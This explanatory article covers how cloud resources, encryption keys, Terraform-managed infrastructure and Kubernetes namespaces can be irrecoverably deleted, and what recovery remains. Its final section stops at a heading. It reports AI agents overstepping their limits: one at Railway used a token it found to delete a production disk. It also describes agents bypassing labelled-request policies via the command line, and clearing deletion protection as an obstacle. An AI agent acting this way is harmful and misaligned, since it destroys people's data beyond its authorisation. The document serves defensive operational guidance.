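# Irrecoverable deletion of cloud resources and encryption keys by AI agents

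## What happens to data when a cloud resource is deleted?

Cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, rent out computers, storage and related services over a network. Each item that a customer rents and manages through the provider's interface, such as a database, disk, network or encryption key, is called a resource. Engineers have long created and removed resources by hand or with scripts. Many now give this work to agents, which are AI models that run commands and call programming interfaces on their own to complete a task. An agent with permission to manage a database can often delete it with one command. Whether anyone can recover the data depends on the service and, largely, on settings that someone chose or overlooked months earlier.

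### One request is enough

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the cloud as a shared pool of resources that customers can obtain and release quickly, with little effort and little contact with the provider. When a customer orders a deletion, nobody at the provider checks that it was intended.

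The customer sends a request, a short message to one service's programming interface. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, which describes the company's system for identities and permissions, a request includes the action, the resource and the principal (the person or application behind it), along with details such as the network address and the time. AWS first matches the sender's credential, meaning a password, token or role that lets its holder make requests, to an identity that the account trusts. It then looks up the policies that apply to that identity. AWS denies the request unless a policy allows the action, and one explicit denial overrides any number of permissions. AWS runs the action if the request passes both checks, neither of which covers the reason for the request.

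AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* gives a sample deletion request that fits into a single web address. It contains the name of the action, the name of the database (`mydatabase`), an instruction to skip the final snapshot, a date and a signature. A snapshot is a copy of a disk or database at one moment, usually stored with the same service as the original. Skipping the final snapshot gives up the last chance to make one. The service replies with a description of the database that shows its status as "deleting", and the customer can no longer cancel the deletion.

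Nothing in such a message shows whether a person typed it. An agent on a developer's computer normally uses the developer's credentials, so it can delete any files the developer can. AWS warns on its security blog that ordinary permission policies cannot distinguish the two in this case. Agent requests can be identified if they go through a server that AWS runs using the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. AWS labels each request that passes through such a server and shows customers how to write a policy that refuses deletions with that label. But an agent with command-line access can send the same deletion directly, without the label, and the policy won't apply.

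AWS also advises customers to give each type of agent its own role, which helps unless the agent finds someone else's credential. At Railway, a smaller cloud provider, an agent found such a token and used it to delete a customer's production disk. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway's interface carried out the request exactly as it would have if a script had sent it.

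### From live to overwritten

Data usually remains for a while after a deletion request. The stages below broadly follow those Google Cloud describes for its own services. Names and timings differ between providers, and some services skip a stage.

| Stage | Condition of the data | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Live | In use | Nothing to restore yet |
| Soft-deleted | Intact, but out of use | The customer, alone |
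| Purged or expired | Often intact for a while, but out of the customer's reach | The cloud provider's staff, sometimes |
| Logically deleted from active systems | Gone from production servers, perhaps still in the provider's own backups | The staff in principle; nobody a customer can count on |
| Physically overwritten | Gone | Nobody |

A soft delete marks a resource as deleted but keeps it restorable for a set time, called the recovery window. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes how this works for a disk. Railway's software writes a future deletion time into the disk's record, emails the administrators and waits. If somebody cancels the deletion, the software clears the deletion time and restores the disk. If nobody does, a second program detaches the disk from whatever was using it, and the machine that holds the disk destroys its contents.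 The contents stay unchanged until then, so undoing the deletion doesn't require a backup.

The wait applies only on some code paths, though, so a deletion request can bypass it. Until the agent's deletion, Railway gave customers a recovery window if they deleted a disk through its dashboard, but deleted the disk immediately if the request came through its API. Abdelwahab reports that both now wait. On AWS, deleted disks get a waiting period only if the customer has set one up beforehand. According to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* (2026), the data on a deleted disk is gone unless the disk matches a retention rule in the Recycle Bin, AWS's holding area for deleted items. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) announced this option in November of that year. Before then, customers had to rely on a snapshot.

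A deleted resource can be recovered until its recovery window runs out or somebody purges it, which makes the deletion permanent immediately. Microsoft, for example, lets customers recover deleted resources on its AI platform Foundry for a limited time, but not once they have purged them. A purge takes just one more request, so an agent that finds a soft-deleted resource while tidying up could permanently delete it without touching anything that looks live.

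After that, the customer can no longer recover the data, but the provider's staff may be able to. According to Google Cloud's *Delete instances*, the manual page for deleting Cloud SQL databases, a customer who accidentally deletes a database without taking a final backup can ask support staff within four days to recover it, if it is still recoverable. The limit probably exists because Google Cloud needs up to four days to dismantle the infrastructure under a deleted database.

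In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee tells a customer that a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, yet Railway later recovered the database that the agent had deleted with the same API call. "Permanent" in a provider's manual means that the customer cannot undo the deletion alone. It is sensible to plan as if the provider's staff cannot recover the data either, but still to ask them to try.

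The customer cannot see the next stage. On most of its active systems, the production servers that read and write live data, Google Cloud marks the space of deleted data as free and overwrites it during regular clean-ups, which generally takes about two months from the request. Deleted data stays longer in Google's own backups, which are large snapshots of whole systems, but expires from them within about six months. Google's engineers could perhaps recover one customer's records from such a backup, but the company keeps these backups to rebuild its systems after a catastrophe such as the loss of a data centre.

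Encryption can close that gap early. With encryption at rest, a cloud provider stores data only in scrambled form and unscrambles it with a key when an authorised request reads it. The provider can manage that key, or the customer can control it as a customer-managed key in the provider's key service. Deleting the key makes every copy that depends on it unreadable, however long the copy itself survives. Google Cloud uses this technique, cryptographic erasure, in its file storage service. Google Cloud's *Key version states* applies the same scheme to the keys themselves, classing a key scheduled for destruction as soft-deleted and a destroyed key as logically deleted.

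The final stage is clearing the physical storage. AWS promises in *Data protection in Amazon EBS* that storage blocks hold only zeros or random-looking data before any customer uses them again. For drives that leave service, Google relied on overwriting for nearly two decades. *The future of media sanitization at Google* (Pescitelli, 2025) announced a gradual move, from November 2025, to deleting the drives' encryption keys instead. Customers lose nothing by this change, because they never have the disk. They can't scan it with a recovery tool, as someone can sometimes do to find a photo deleted from a laptop, so they can't recover their data without the provider's help even during the weeks when the bytes still exist.

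### Re-creating a resource and restoring its contents

An agent that deletes a database can create another with the same name and settings, but the new database will be empty. Cloud SQL even makes the old name available immediately. A monitoring tool that checks only whether the database responds will not detect the missing data. Restoring the data requires either the soft-deleted original or a copy.

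Re-creating a deleted resource can also prevent its recovery. On Azure, a storage account holds a customer's files, and customers can sometimes restore a deleted account themselves. One of Microsoft's conditions is that nobody has created a new account with the same name since the deletion. An agent that notices its mistake and quickly re-creates the account under the same name may therefore block recovery of the original.

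Restoring a snapshot does not fully recreate the deleted database. An AWS database snapshot can only be restored to a new database, according to AWS's *Restoring to a DB instance*. AWS notes that customers may then have to point their applications to a new network address. The new database also starts with default parameters and the default security group (the rules on who may connect), according to AWS's *RestoreDBInstanceFromDBSnapshot*. If engineers had tuned the old database, someone has to remember the changes to reapply them. Any data added or changed after the snapshot was taken will be missing.

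Undoing a deletion usually recovers more than restoring from a copy. A disk recovered from AWS's Recycle Bin keeps its labels, permissions and encryption status, as well as any data written since the last snapshot. When Google's staff recover a deleted Cloud SQL database, they also recover its old addresses and backups, whereas a customer who restores from a final backup may get a different address.

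Recovery is more complicated on Azure. Microsoft tries to recover deleted storage accounts but does not guarantee success, and a recovered account comes back without its private endpoints, the connections that link it to the customer's internal network. If the resource group (the folder that contained the account) was also deleted, the customer must re-create it first, because Azure cannot recover resource groups. If the account used a customer-managed key and the vault holding that key was deleted, the vault must be restored before the account. Recovery can fail if these steps are done in the wrong order.

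### Snapshots and independent backups

Cloud providers keep several copies of most data, often in different data centres. This replication protects against hardware failure but not against a valid delete request, because the provider applies the deletion to every copy.

Snapshots are more likely to survive, but whether they do depends on choices the sender of the delete request can make. When a customer deletes an AWS database, AWS by default also deletes the automated backups, which nobody can then recover, but keeps snapshots the customer took manually. AWS also takes a final snapshot unless the request turns it off, as the sample request above does. Without a final snapshot, the customer can restore only from an older manual snapshot, or from the automated backups if they chose to retain them. Cloud SQL deletes both on-demand and automated backups unless the customer has arranged to keep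 them.

According to Google Cloud, backups that a Cloud SQL customer keeps become independent of the database and belong to the project, the container for a group of the customer's resources. But deleting the project acts as a request to delete everything in it, so one command covers both the database and its retained backups.

A backup is fully independent only if the credential that can delete the original cannot delete the backup. In practice, that means keeping it in a separate account with separate credentials, and perhaps with a different cloud provider. The backup also needs an encryption key that the same credential cannot destroy. Snapshots are quicker to make and restore, and they are often all a company needs after a mistaken deletion that leaves them intact. They are a poor defence against an agent that has permission to delete both the original and its snapshots and believes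 it is cleaning up.

### A web shop as an example

A small, hypothetical web shop sells bicycle parts and rents all its infrastructure from one cloud provider. Its database, `shop-db`, holds customer and order records. A bucket (a container for files), `shop-files`, holds product photos and invoices. A cluster, `shop-cluster`, is a group of machines that runs the website, with an attached disk that stores customer reviews. One customer-managed key, `shop-key`, encrypts the database, its snapshots, the bucket and the disk.

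The database service makes an automated backup every night, and the shop's only engineer takes a manual snapshot on the first of each month. There is no independent backup. The agent that helps with maintenance uses the engineer's credential, which allows every action.

On the 23rd the engineer asks the agent to remove an old test database. The agent deletes `shop-db` by mistake and skips the final snapshot because it assumes a test database doesn't need one. If the provider uses the same defaults as AWS, the nightly backups are deleted too, but the manual snapshot remains. The agent then notices that the website is failing and creates a new, empty `shop-db`. The site comes back up, but customers who log in see no past orders. The manual snapshot is still readable, but only because the agent left `shop-key` alone. To recover the lost data, the engineer has to build another database from the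 snapshot, connect the website to it and use payment records and emails to work out what people bought in the past three weeks.

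## What does terraform destroy remove, and can it take the backups too?

The agent in the web-shop example deleted one database with one request. Many companies instead manage their resources through infrastructure as code, where engineers describe the resources in text files and a tool works out which requests will create, change or delete them. The most widely used tool is HashiCorp's Terraform, with a market share of 62% according to Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*. Its `terraform destroy` command can delete everything in a system, and some default settings make it delete backups as well.

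### Configuration, state, plan and apply

An engineer or agent first writes a configuration, a set of files in which each block describes one resource. A block for a database might give its name, size and the key that encrypts it. Terraform also keeps a state file, its record of which real resources belong to the configuration. It needs this record because, as Yang and colleagues explain, a cloud provider has no central list of what a customer has built. Each service has its own interface, and Terraform can look up a resource only if it already has a record of it.

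The `terraform plan` command compares the configuration with the state file and the current settings of the resources that file lists. It prints the creations, changes and deletions that would make the actual resources match the configuration. `terraform apply` carries them out. A Terraform plugin (officially a "provider") turns each step into requests to a specific cloud provider, and Terraform updates the state file as it goes.

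According to HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command*, `terraform destroy` is shorthand for `terraform apply -destroy`, which makes a plan to delete everything the configuration manages. `terraform plan -destroy` shows that plan without running it. The `-target` option limits the deletion to one resource and whatever depends on it, so targeting an encryption key also deletes any database that uses it.

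Terraform deletes resources in the reverse order of their creation, so that it doesn't remove a resource that another still relies on. Terraform Essentials' *destroy*, a training guide, explains that this sometimes fails partway because the cloud provider has only marked one resource for deletion when Terraform tries to remove the next. It recommends running the command again.

### The state file sets the scope

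HashiCorp's beginner tutorial *Destroy infrastructure* states that `terraform destroy` terminates all the resources in the state. Terraform works from whichever state file it has loaded, even if an engineer asked the agent to remove a test environment and the agent believes it is doing so.

Suppose the web shop now uses Terraform on AWS, with separate production and test projects. The production state file lists `shop-db`, `shop-files`, `shop-cluster`, the cluster's disk and `shop-key`. The test state file lists only `test-db`. The production configuration turns on nightly backups of `shop-db`, skips the database's final snapshot and otherwise uses the plugin's defaults. The engineer asks the agent to remove the test environment, and the agent runs `terraform destroy`.

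| State file loaded | What the command deletes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The right one (test) | `test-db` | All of production |
| None | Nothing, because an empty state lists no resources | Everything, including `test-db` |
| The wrong one (production) | `shop-cluster`, its disk, and `shop-db` with its nightly backups; Terraform also schedules `shop-key` for destruction | `test-db`, the files in `shop-files` and the manual snapshot, but nobody can read the files or the snapshot once the key is gone |

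The manual snapshot survives the third case only because the engineer took it outside Terraform. If the engineer had created it through Terraform, the state file would list it and Terraform would delete it too.

A missing state file does no immediate damage, but the next `terraform apply` treats every resource in the configuration as new. It fails where a name is already in use and creates duplicates elsewhere. If an agent then loads an old state file that lists the originals and tries to clean up the duplicates, it deletes the originals. DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, lost its production database in much this way.

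An outdated state file causes the opposite problem. Google warns in the upgrade guide for its plugin that restoring an earlier version of the file leaves Terraform with no record of anything it has created since. Engineers must then import those resources into the state or delete them by hand.

An agent can easily check the scope of a destroy before running it. `terraform state list` prints every resource in the loaded state file, and a destroy plan ends with a count of the resources to be deleted. In the web shop example, an agent that expected to delete one resource should have stopped when the plan showed five.

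### Deletions without a destroy command

An ordinary `terraform apply` can also delete a database. If the cloud provider's API does not allow an attribute to be changed on a live resource, Terraform destroys the resource and creates it again, according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*. Engineers call this forced replacement. By default, Terraform deletes the old resource before it creates the new one. The `create_before_destroy` setting reverses the order, which shortens the outage but does not copy the data to the new resource.

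Which changes force a replacement depends on the plugin and its version. OpenFabr's *Resource*, an older copy of the AWS plugin's manual page for databases, marks the database's identifier as forcing replacement, so editing a name could delete the database. It also marks the block that requests a restore to an earlier point in time, so an engineer who adds that block to an existing database to recover some lost rows would delete the database. The plan shows "forces replacement" beside the attribute responsible, but this is easy to miss among dozens of harmless changes.

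Removing a resource's block from the configuration also deletes the resource, because Terraform plans to destroy anything in the state file that the configuration no longer describes. Renaming a block has the same effect unless the engineer adds an instruction that the resource has moved, since Terraform treats the old name as a deletion and the new name as a new resource. An agent that tidies configuration files for readability could therefore schedule the deletion of a production database without calling any cloud service.

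Terraform normally waits for someone to type "yes" before an apply. The `-auto-approve` option skips this prompt, as Leyaa's *How to Use Terraform Destroy* describes. Automated pipelines use it because nobody is there to type, and some people use it out of habit. *Terraform Essentials*, for example, describes starting with it on certain clouds because the command so often needs a second run. An agent can pass the option or type "yes" itself, so the prompt protects the data only if a person reads the plan first.

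### Why applying again does not restore the data

Running `terraform apply` after `terraform destroy` doesn't restore deleted data, although HashiCorp's tutorial calls `destroy` the inverse of `apply`. A configuration describes a database's engine, size and network but contains none of its rows. phoenixNAP's *terraform destroy Command* (2026) points out that the command deletes the data stored on the infrastructure but leaves the configuration files on the user's computer. Applying those files again therefore creates an empty database, like the replacement `shop-db` in the earlier example.

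Terraform has no rollback command. If the fourth deletion in a plan fails, the first three are not undone. Restoring yesterday's state file doesn't recover the data, because the file lists resources but holds no copy of their contents. Terraform will find the resources missing and plan to create empty ones.

To recover data through Terraform, an engineer has to create the new database from a surviving copy. The AWS plugin's `snapshot_identifier` argument does this from a named snapshot. Recovery after a mistaken `destroy` therefore depends on which snapshots and backups the plugin's settings preserved.

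### Plugin defaults that decide recoverability

The same command has quite different consequences on the three large cloud providers, because the people who maintain each plugin chose different defaults.

| Plugin and setting | Default | Effect on a destroy |
|---|---|---|
| AWS database: `skip_final_snapshot` | `false` | The plugin asks AWS for a final snapshot, and needs a name for it |
| AWS database: `delete_automated_backups` | `true` | AWS deletes the automated backups along with the database |
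| AWS database: `backup_retention_period` | `0` | AWS makes no automated backups in the first place |
| AWS database: `deletion_protection` | `false` | AWS accepts the delete request |
| AWS bucket: `force_destroy` | `false` | The deletion fails if the bucket still holds files |
| Google Cloud SQL database: `deletion_protection` | `true` | Terraform refuses to delete the database |
| Most Google resources: `deletion_policy` | `DELETE` | Terraform deletes the resource |
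| Azure key vault: `purge_soft_delete_on_destroy` | `true` | The plugin deletes the vault and then purges it |
| Azure keys: `purge_soft_deleted_keys_on_destroy` | `true` | The plugin does the same to each key |

The database defaults for AWS come from the reference pages of Pulumi, a rival tool that builds its AWS package on the Terraform plugin. The older manual page at OpenFabr gives the same values. The safest of these defaults, taking a final snapshot, is also the easiest to lose. When `skip_final_snapshot` is `false`, the destroy stops with an error unless the configuration names the snapshot in `final_snapshot_identifier`. The agent can clear the error by adding a name or by setting `skip_final_snapshot` to `true`. The basic example on the plugin's manual page uses `true`, and an agent that has learned from many such examples may well write the same line in a production configuration.

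By default, Terraform's AWS plugin deletes automated backups along with the database, as AWS itself does. In GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, the software company's engineers asked to change this setting in their own deployment toolkit so that they could restore from retained backups if Terraform inadvertently deleted a database. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* describes one exception. If the customer has replicated the automated backups to another AWS region, those copies survive even when the customer chooses not to keep any backups.

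Changing the setting in the same apply that replaces the database may be too late. In *Issue*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user describes a point-in-time restore that made Terraform delete and re-create the database. The user had set `delete_automated_backups` to `false` and still lost the backups. This is one user's account and the cause is uncertain, but the plugin probably takes such settings from the state file when it deletes a resource. If the user changed the setting in the same apply that replaced the database, the state file would still have held the old value. It is safer to apply the protective setting alone and check that it has reached the state file before making the risky change.

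AWS refuses to delete a bucket that still holds files, so by default `terraform destroy` fails on it. Setting `force_destroy` to `true` makes the plugin first delete everything in the bucket, including any earlier file versions. People turn this setting on for test buckets, where the refusal is a nuisance, and then copy the block elsewhere.

Google went furthest in protecting databases by default. It added a `deletion_protection` setting to Cloud SQL databases with a default of `true`, according to its plugin's release notes. To delete a database, the operator must set the value to `false`, run `terraform apply` to update the state file, and then destroy the database, according to the plugin's manual. A GitHub issue lists the same default for Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run software in containers) from version 5.0 of the plugin. In version 6.0, Google Cloud extended some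 form of default protection to several other resources, including folders and projects.

Google Cloud's *Deletion policy*, a guide for the plugin's developers, describes a more general setting that nearly all of the plugin's resources now have. `DELETE` allows deletion, `PREVENT` makes the command fail, and `ABANDON` removes the resource from the state file but leaves it running. To stop Terraform from managing a database without deleting it, an agent needs `ABANDON`. The default is `DELETE`, although Google Cloud recommends that developers choose `PREVENT` for resources where an accidental deletion would matter.

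Azure's plugin has the most dangerous default on the list. Microsoft explains that permanently deleting a key vault, which stores encryption keys and passwords, normally takes two operations, a deletion and then a purge. The plugin performs both during a single `terraform destroy`. HashiCorp's *Guide* for contributors to the plugin shows `purge_soft_delete_on_destroy` with a default of `true`, and OpenFabr's *AzureRM Provider* lists the same default for individual keys, secrets and certificates. A customer who relies on Azure's recovery window for keys may therefore have none when Terraform deletes the keys.

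A practical reason for the purge is that a soft-deleted vault keeps its name, so creating a new vault with that name can fail. HashiCorp's guide also requires each new setting to default to the plugin's previous behavior so that an upgrade doesn't change anyone's results, which keeps unsafe defaults in place. HashiCorp's *Terraform AzureRM provider 5.0 now generally available*, the announcement of the plugin's latest major version, describes new validation checks and many removed resources but doesn't list a change to the purge default among its highlights.

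A second apply usually builds empty resources, but Azure is an exception if the engineer switches off purging for both vaults and keys. The plugin's `recover_soft_deleted_key_vaults` setting, which is on by default, then recovers a soft-deleted vault when the configuration defines one with the same name. Customers can also turn on purge protection in Azure itself, which is off by default according to Palo Alto Networks. Azure then rejects any purge until the retention period ends, whichever tool sends the request.

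### What prevent_destroy and deletion protection block

Terraform has its own safeguard that works with every plugin. If an engineer adds `prevent_destroy = true` to a resource's block, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy that resource, whether through `terraform destroy` or forced replacement. HashiCorp suggests the setting for resources that are hard to recreate, such as databases, but advises using it sparingly because it also blocks some legitimate changes.

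Terraform does not record `prevent_destroy` in the state file, so the setting works only while the resource block is in the configuration. If an agent deletes the whole block, the next apply destroys the database that the setting protected. In the web shop's third case, the agent was working in the test project with the production state file. Terraform had not loaded the production configuration, so any `prevent_destroy` lines there would have had no effect.

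The setting also accepts only fixed values because, according to HashiCorp, Terraform processes it too early to evaluate an expression. A team that uses one configuration for both test and production therefore can't use a variable to turn the setting on only in production, and may leave it out so that test environments stay easy to remove.

Google's `deletion_policy` avoids the first weakness. The plugin reads it from the state file, so a resource set to `PREVENT` stays protected after somebody removes its block. But both settings restrict only Terraform, so an agent with the right credential can still delete the database through the cloud provider's command-line tool.

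Deletion protection in the cloud service stops `terraform destroy`. When this setting is on, the service rejects every request to delete the resource, whether it comes from Terraform, a script or a person using the web console. AWS turns it on by default for databases that people create in the console, but the Terraform plugin leaves it off by default. A database that an engineer created in the console may therefore be better protected than one that an agent created with Terraform.

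Terraform's Google Cloud plugin has two deletion protection settings with easily confused names. `deletion_protection` is a check inside Terraform, while `deletion_protection_enabled` controls the protection in the Cloud SQL service. Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance* states that the service's protection is on by default for databases created through the console or Terraform, and off for those created in other ways. Anyone who depends on deletion protection should check the live database to see which of the two is on.

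Even when deletion protection is set in Cloud SQL itself, it does not prevent anyone from editing the database, deleting one of its backups or deleting the project that contains it. An agent could therefore delete the backups while the protected database keeps running.

Deletion protection is also easy to switch off. On AWS, one call to modify the database turns it off without an outage. On Google Cloud, anyone with permission to edit the database can also turn off its protection. Deletion protection therefore adds a step for an agent that holds the engineer's credential. That step helps against a deletion the agent did not intend, but it does much less against an agent that is trying to delete the database, because the agent will treat the refusal as another error to fix.

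The wording of the error makes this more likely. In *How to prevent google_sql_database_instance to be replaced*, another thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user reports that Terraform tried to replace a Cloud SQL database on every apply. Each time, it stopped with an error saying that deletion protection was on and advising, "Set it to false to proceed with instance deletion". The user wanted to get rid of the error without deleting anything. Following the advice would have cleared the error but deleted the data. The right fix was to find the attribute that forced the replacement. An agent whose task is to get the apply working sees the same advice and faces the same choice.

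### OpenTofu, Pulumi and CloudFormation

Other tools share most of this design. OpenTofu is an open-source offshoot of Terraform that kept its state files, commands and plugins, so the plugin defaults above apply there too. Pulumi lets engineers describe resources in general-purpose programming languages and also keeps a state. It reuses several Terraform plugins and inherits their defaults. Pulumi's *Migrating from GCP 7.x to 8.x* (2026) warns users that several Google resources now have deletion protection on by default, which blocks `pulumi destroy`.

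CloudFormation, AWS's own tool, has safer defaults for databases. It manages resources in stacks, which are groups that AWS creates and deletes together. AWS's *class CfnDBInstance (construct)* describes a deletion policy with three choices for a database when someone deletes its stack: keep the database, delete it, or delete it after taking a snapshot. For an ordinary standalone database, CloudFormation takes the snapshot unless the customer chooses otherwise, without requiring a name for it. An agent that deletes the wrong stack would usually leave one recent copy of the database.

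Replacement is still a risk. According to the reference pages of Pulumi, which also supports AWS's resource types, CloudFormation creates an empty database and deletes the original if a change forces a replacement and the configuration doesn't name a snapshot to start from.

### Agents that repair drift

All these tools act on a written description of the infrastructure, which can go out of date. Yang and colleagues interviewed people at a major cloud provider and found that engineers change resources directly, instead of through Terraform, to fix an outage quickly, try out performance settings, or add temporary logging while they look for a fault. If nobody then updates the configuration, it no longer matches the infrastructure, which engineers call drift.

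Drift can lead to deletion because the next apply reverses changes made by hand. If an engineer turns on deletion protection in the AWS console during an incident, and the configuration still has it off, Terraform turns it off again. If the engineer changed an attribute that Terraform cannot edit in place, the apply replaces the resource, deleting the original. `terraform destroy` doesn't delete resources created by hand, because the state file doesn't list them, but Terraform can't rebuild them either.

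Yang and colleagues built an agent, NSync, to repair drift by correcting the configuration. NSync reads the cloud provider's log of requests, uses a language model to infer what the engineer was trying to do, and updates the configuration files to match. Its tools are read-only because a test on live infrastructure could do real damage, so it can check syntax and preview a plan but cannot apply one.

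The researchers used realistic operations from published cloud examples to create drift in five real Terraform projects, the largest with more than a thousand resources. They then compared NSync with an off-the-shelf Claude agent on the resulting 372 cases, each with a known correct answer.

| | Correct on the first attempt | Correct in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf Claude agent | 49% | 71% |
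| NSync | 80% | 95% |
| NSync, reusing lessons from earlier repairs | – | 97% |

NSync's headline figure is 97%, but its first-attempt score matters more in production, where a wrong apply may delete something before anyone can retry. On the first attempt, NSync got one case in five wrong and the ordinary agent about half. Some of those errors, such as a missing label, would be harmless, but others could make the next apply replace or remove a resource. The agents date from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. NSync's design, in which the agent proposes a configuration change and something other than the agent decides whether to apply it, still seems right for them.

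## What is lost when a Kubernetes namespace is deleted?

Terraform can create a whole cluster as one resource, but engineers usually manage the software inside it with Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs in containers. A Kubernetes cluster stores objects in a database called etcd. Each object is a record of something that should exist, such as a program to run, a password or a request for storage. Programs called controllers watch these objects and start, stop or delete things to match. People and agents change the objects by sending requests to the cluster's API server, usually with the command-line tool `kubectl`. A namespace is a named group of objects within the cluster. A company might have one for each team, or one for development and one for production.

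Agents already work directly on clusters. In *Can An AI Agent Debug Kubernetes?*, Billey (2026) broke a test cluster in five ways and tried three open-source agents on it. One of them made the repairs on its own. An agent with that much access may well also be able to delete a namespace, which takes one command.

### Terminating and finalizers

The official Kubernetes manual page *Share a Cluster with Namespaces* warns that `kubectl delete namespace` "deletes everything under the namespace!" Once the namespace's status changes to Terminating, nobody can create new objects in it, and the deletion continues in the background.

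Older versions of Kubernetes deleted a namespace's contents in a semi-random order and could remove a network restriction while the program it protected was still running. *KEP-5080* (2024), a design proposal that became a stable feature in version 1.34, fixed this. Kubernetes now deletes the pods (the units in which it runs containers), waits for them to stop, and then deletes everything else in no particular order.

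Some objects take longer to delete because they have finalizers, which are labels that delay deletion until some cleanup is finished. According to Kubernetes' *Finalizers*, when the API server receives a delete request for such an object, it writes a deletion time into the object's record. The responsible controller does the cleanup and removes its finalizer, and Kubernetes deletes the object once no finalizers remain.

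Nobody can clear this deletion time, unlike the one in Railway's soft delete. Once someone has requested an object's deletion, it can only be replaced by creating a similar one. Kubernetes also doesn't keep deleted objects. CNCFStack's *object lifecycle*, a copy of the project's developer documentation, explains that the API server doesn't distinguish a deleted object from one that never existed. A namespace therefore has no recovery window, even while it is still Terminating.

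### From the claim to the disk

A database in Kubernetes normally keeps its data on a disk outside the cluster's own records. A volume claim inside the namespace requests storage of a certain size. Kubernetes ties each claim to one persistent volume, which belongs to the whole cluster and represents a real disk at the cloud provider.

Deleting the namespace deletes the claim. What happens to the disk then depends on the volume's reclaim policy, according to Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes*. Under `Delete`, Kubernetes deletes both the volume and the disk. Under `Retain`, it keeps both and marks the volume as released.

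Many clusters automatically create a volume for each claim that needs one. The volume takes its policy from its storage class, a template that administrators configure. The default policy is `Delete`, so deleting a namespace also deletes its disks unless someone has chosen a different policy. Some providers set a different default. Catalyst Cloud's *Persistent volume retention* gives `Retain` as the company's default, but adds that the policy has no effect if someone deletes the whole cluster first, as Terraform can.

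If somebody deletes a claim on a disk while a pod is using it, Kubernetes delays the deletion until the pod stops. This safeguard protects a running database when an agent deletes only its claim, but it hardly helps when the agent deletes the namespace, because that stops the pods first.

Platform9's *Recover Persistent Volumes from "Terminating" State* describes a mistake that this kind of safeguard did contain. Someone ran `kubectl delete pv --all` with a namespace specified, apparently expecting that to limit the command. Persistent volumes don't belong to namespaces, so the command marked every volume in the cluster for deletion. Because each volume was still tied to a claim, a finalizer kept it in place. But the deletion time that marks a volume cannot be removed, so the engineers still had to make repairs.

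An agent can check the volumes' reclaim policies before it deletes anything. `kubectl get pv` lists each volume with its policy and its claim, and Kubernetes' *Change the Reclaim Policy of a PersistentVolume* gives a one-line command that switches an existing volume to `Retain`. Changing the storage class isn't enough, because existing volumes keep their old policy. The command should also work for a few moments after a mistaken namespace deletion, because the volumes are outside the namespace and Kubernetes applies the policy only once the claim is gone.

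The obvious check before deleting a namespace, `kubectl get all`, lists only a few common types of object. It leaves out persistent volume claims and the Secrets that store passwords. An agent could run it, see nothing important and delete a namespace that holds a database's only persistent volume claim.

### Snapshots have their own policy

Kubernetes can also request snapshots from the cloud provider, and it represents them much as it represents disks. According to Kubernetes' *Volume Snapshots*, a `VolumeSnapshot` is a user's request for a snapshot, and a `VolumeSnapshotContent` represents the snapshot itself. The `VolumeSnapshot` is inside the namespace, and the `VolumeSnapshotContent` is outside it.

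Deleting a namespace also deletes the snapshot requests in it, which triggers each snapshot's deletion policy. `Delete` removes the underlying snapshot, and `Retain` keeps it. Kubernetes' *Volume Snapshot Classes* states that administrators must specify this policy when they set up a class of snapshots, so there is no built-in default. An administrator who copies the setting from an example may choose the policy without noticing.

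A disk and its snapshots have separate deletion policies, so either can be kept with `Retain` while the other is deleted. If both are set to `Delete`, deleting the namespace removes the database and the snapshots taken to protect it. Snapshots taken directly through the cloud provider survive because the cluster has no object for them.

### Two databases in one namespace

Suppose the web shop also runs two small databases inside `shop-cluster`, in a namespace called `shop`. One holds customer reviews, and its volume uses the default policy, `Delete`. The other holds bookings for the repair workshop, and the engineer set its volume to `Retain`. Kubernetes takes nightly snapshots of each volume and gives them the same deletion policy as the volume. Last month the engineer also used the cloud provider's console to take one snapshot of the reviews disk. The agent is asked to remove an abandoned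 test namespace but deletes `shop` instead.

| | Reviews (`Delete`) | Bookings (`Retain`) |
|---|---|---|
| Pods, settings and stored passwords | Gone | Gone |
| Volume claim | Gone | Gone |
| Persistent volume | Gone | Remains, marked as released |
| Disk at the cloud provider | Deleted | Intact, with data up to the shutdown |
| Nightly snapshots | Deleted | Remain at the cloud provider |
| Snapshot from the console | Remains, a month old | None taken |

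The shop has lost a month of reviews, unless the cloud provider has a recovery window for deleted disks and the engineer acts within it. It has lost no bookings, but the booking system is down and needs some manual work, including replacing the passwords, before it can run again. If the booking software encrypted customers' phone numbers with a key kept only in the namespace, those numbers are now unreadable, although the disk that holds them is undamaged.

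### Reconnecting a retained disk

Kubernetes doesn't give a released volume to the next claim, because the previous owner's data is still on it. The engineer has to connect it by hand:

1. Re-create the namespace, but don't start the database yet.
2. Remove the volume's `claimRef` field, which still names the deleted claim. The volume's status changes to available.
3. Create a claim with the original name, and enter the volume's name in its `volumeName` field. The claim can't ask for more space than the volume has, and its storage class must match.
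4. Start the database and check that the old records are there.

Another claim could take the volume between the second and third steps. To prevent that, the engineer can write the new claim's name and namespace into `claimRef` instead of leaving it empty. Under `Retain`, the disk still exists even if someone has deleted the volume object as well, and a new volume object can point to it.

Red Hat's *Cluster recovery from persistent volumes* recommends the same approach, re-creating the original claims, for a messaging system that lost its namespace. If the engineer applies the database's usual configuration before re-creating the claims, the cluster may create a new, empty disk and start the database on it, because the claim in that configuration doesn't name the old volume.

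A retained disk looks like waste until someone reconnects it, because nothing uses it and the company still pays for it. The official steps for cleaning up a released volume end with deleting the disk, so an agent told to cut storage costs could follow them correctly and destroy the only copy of the data.

### What Git, etcd backups and Velero recover

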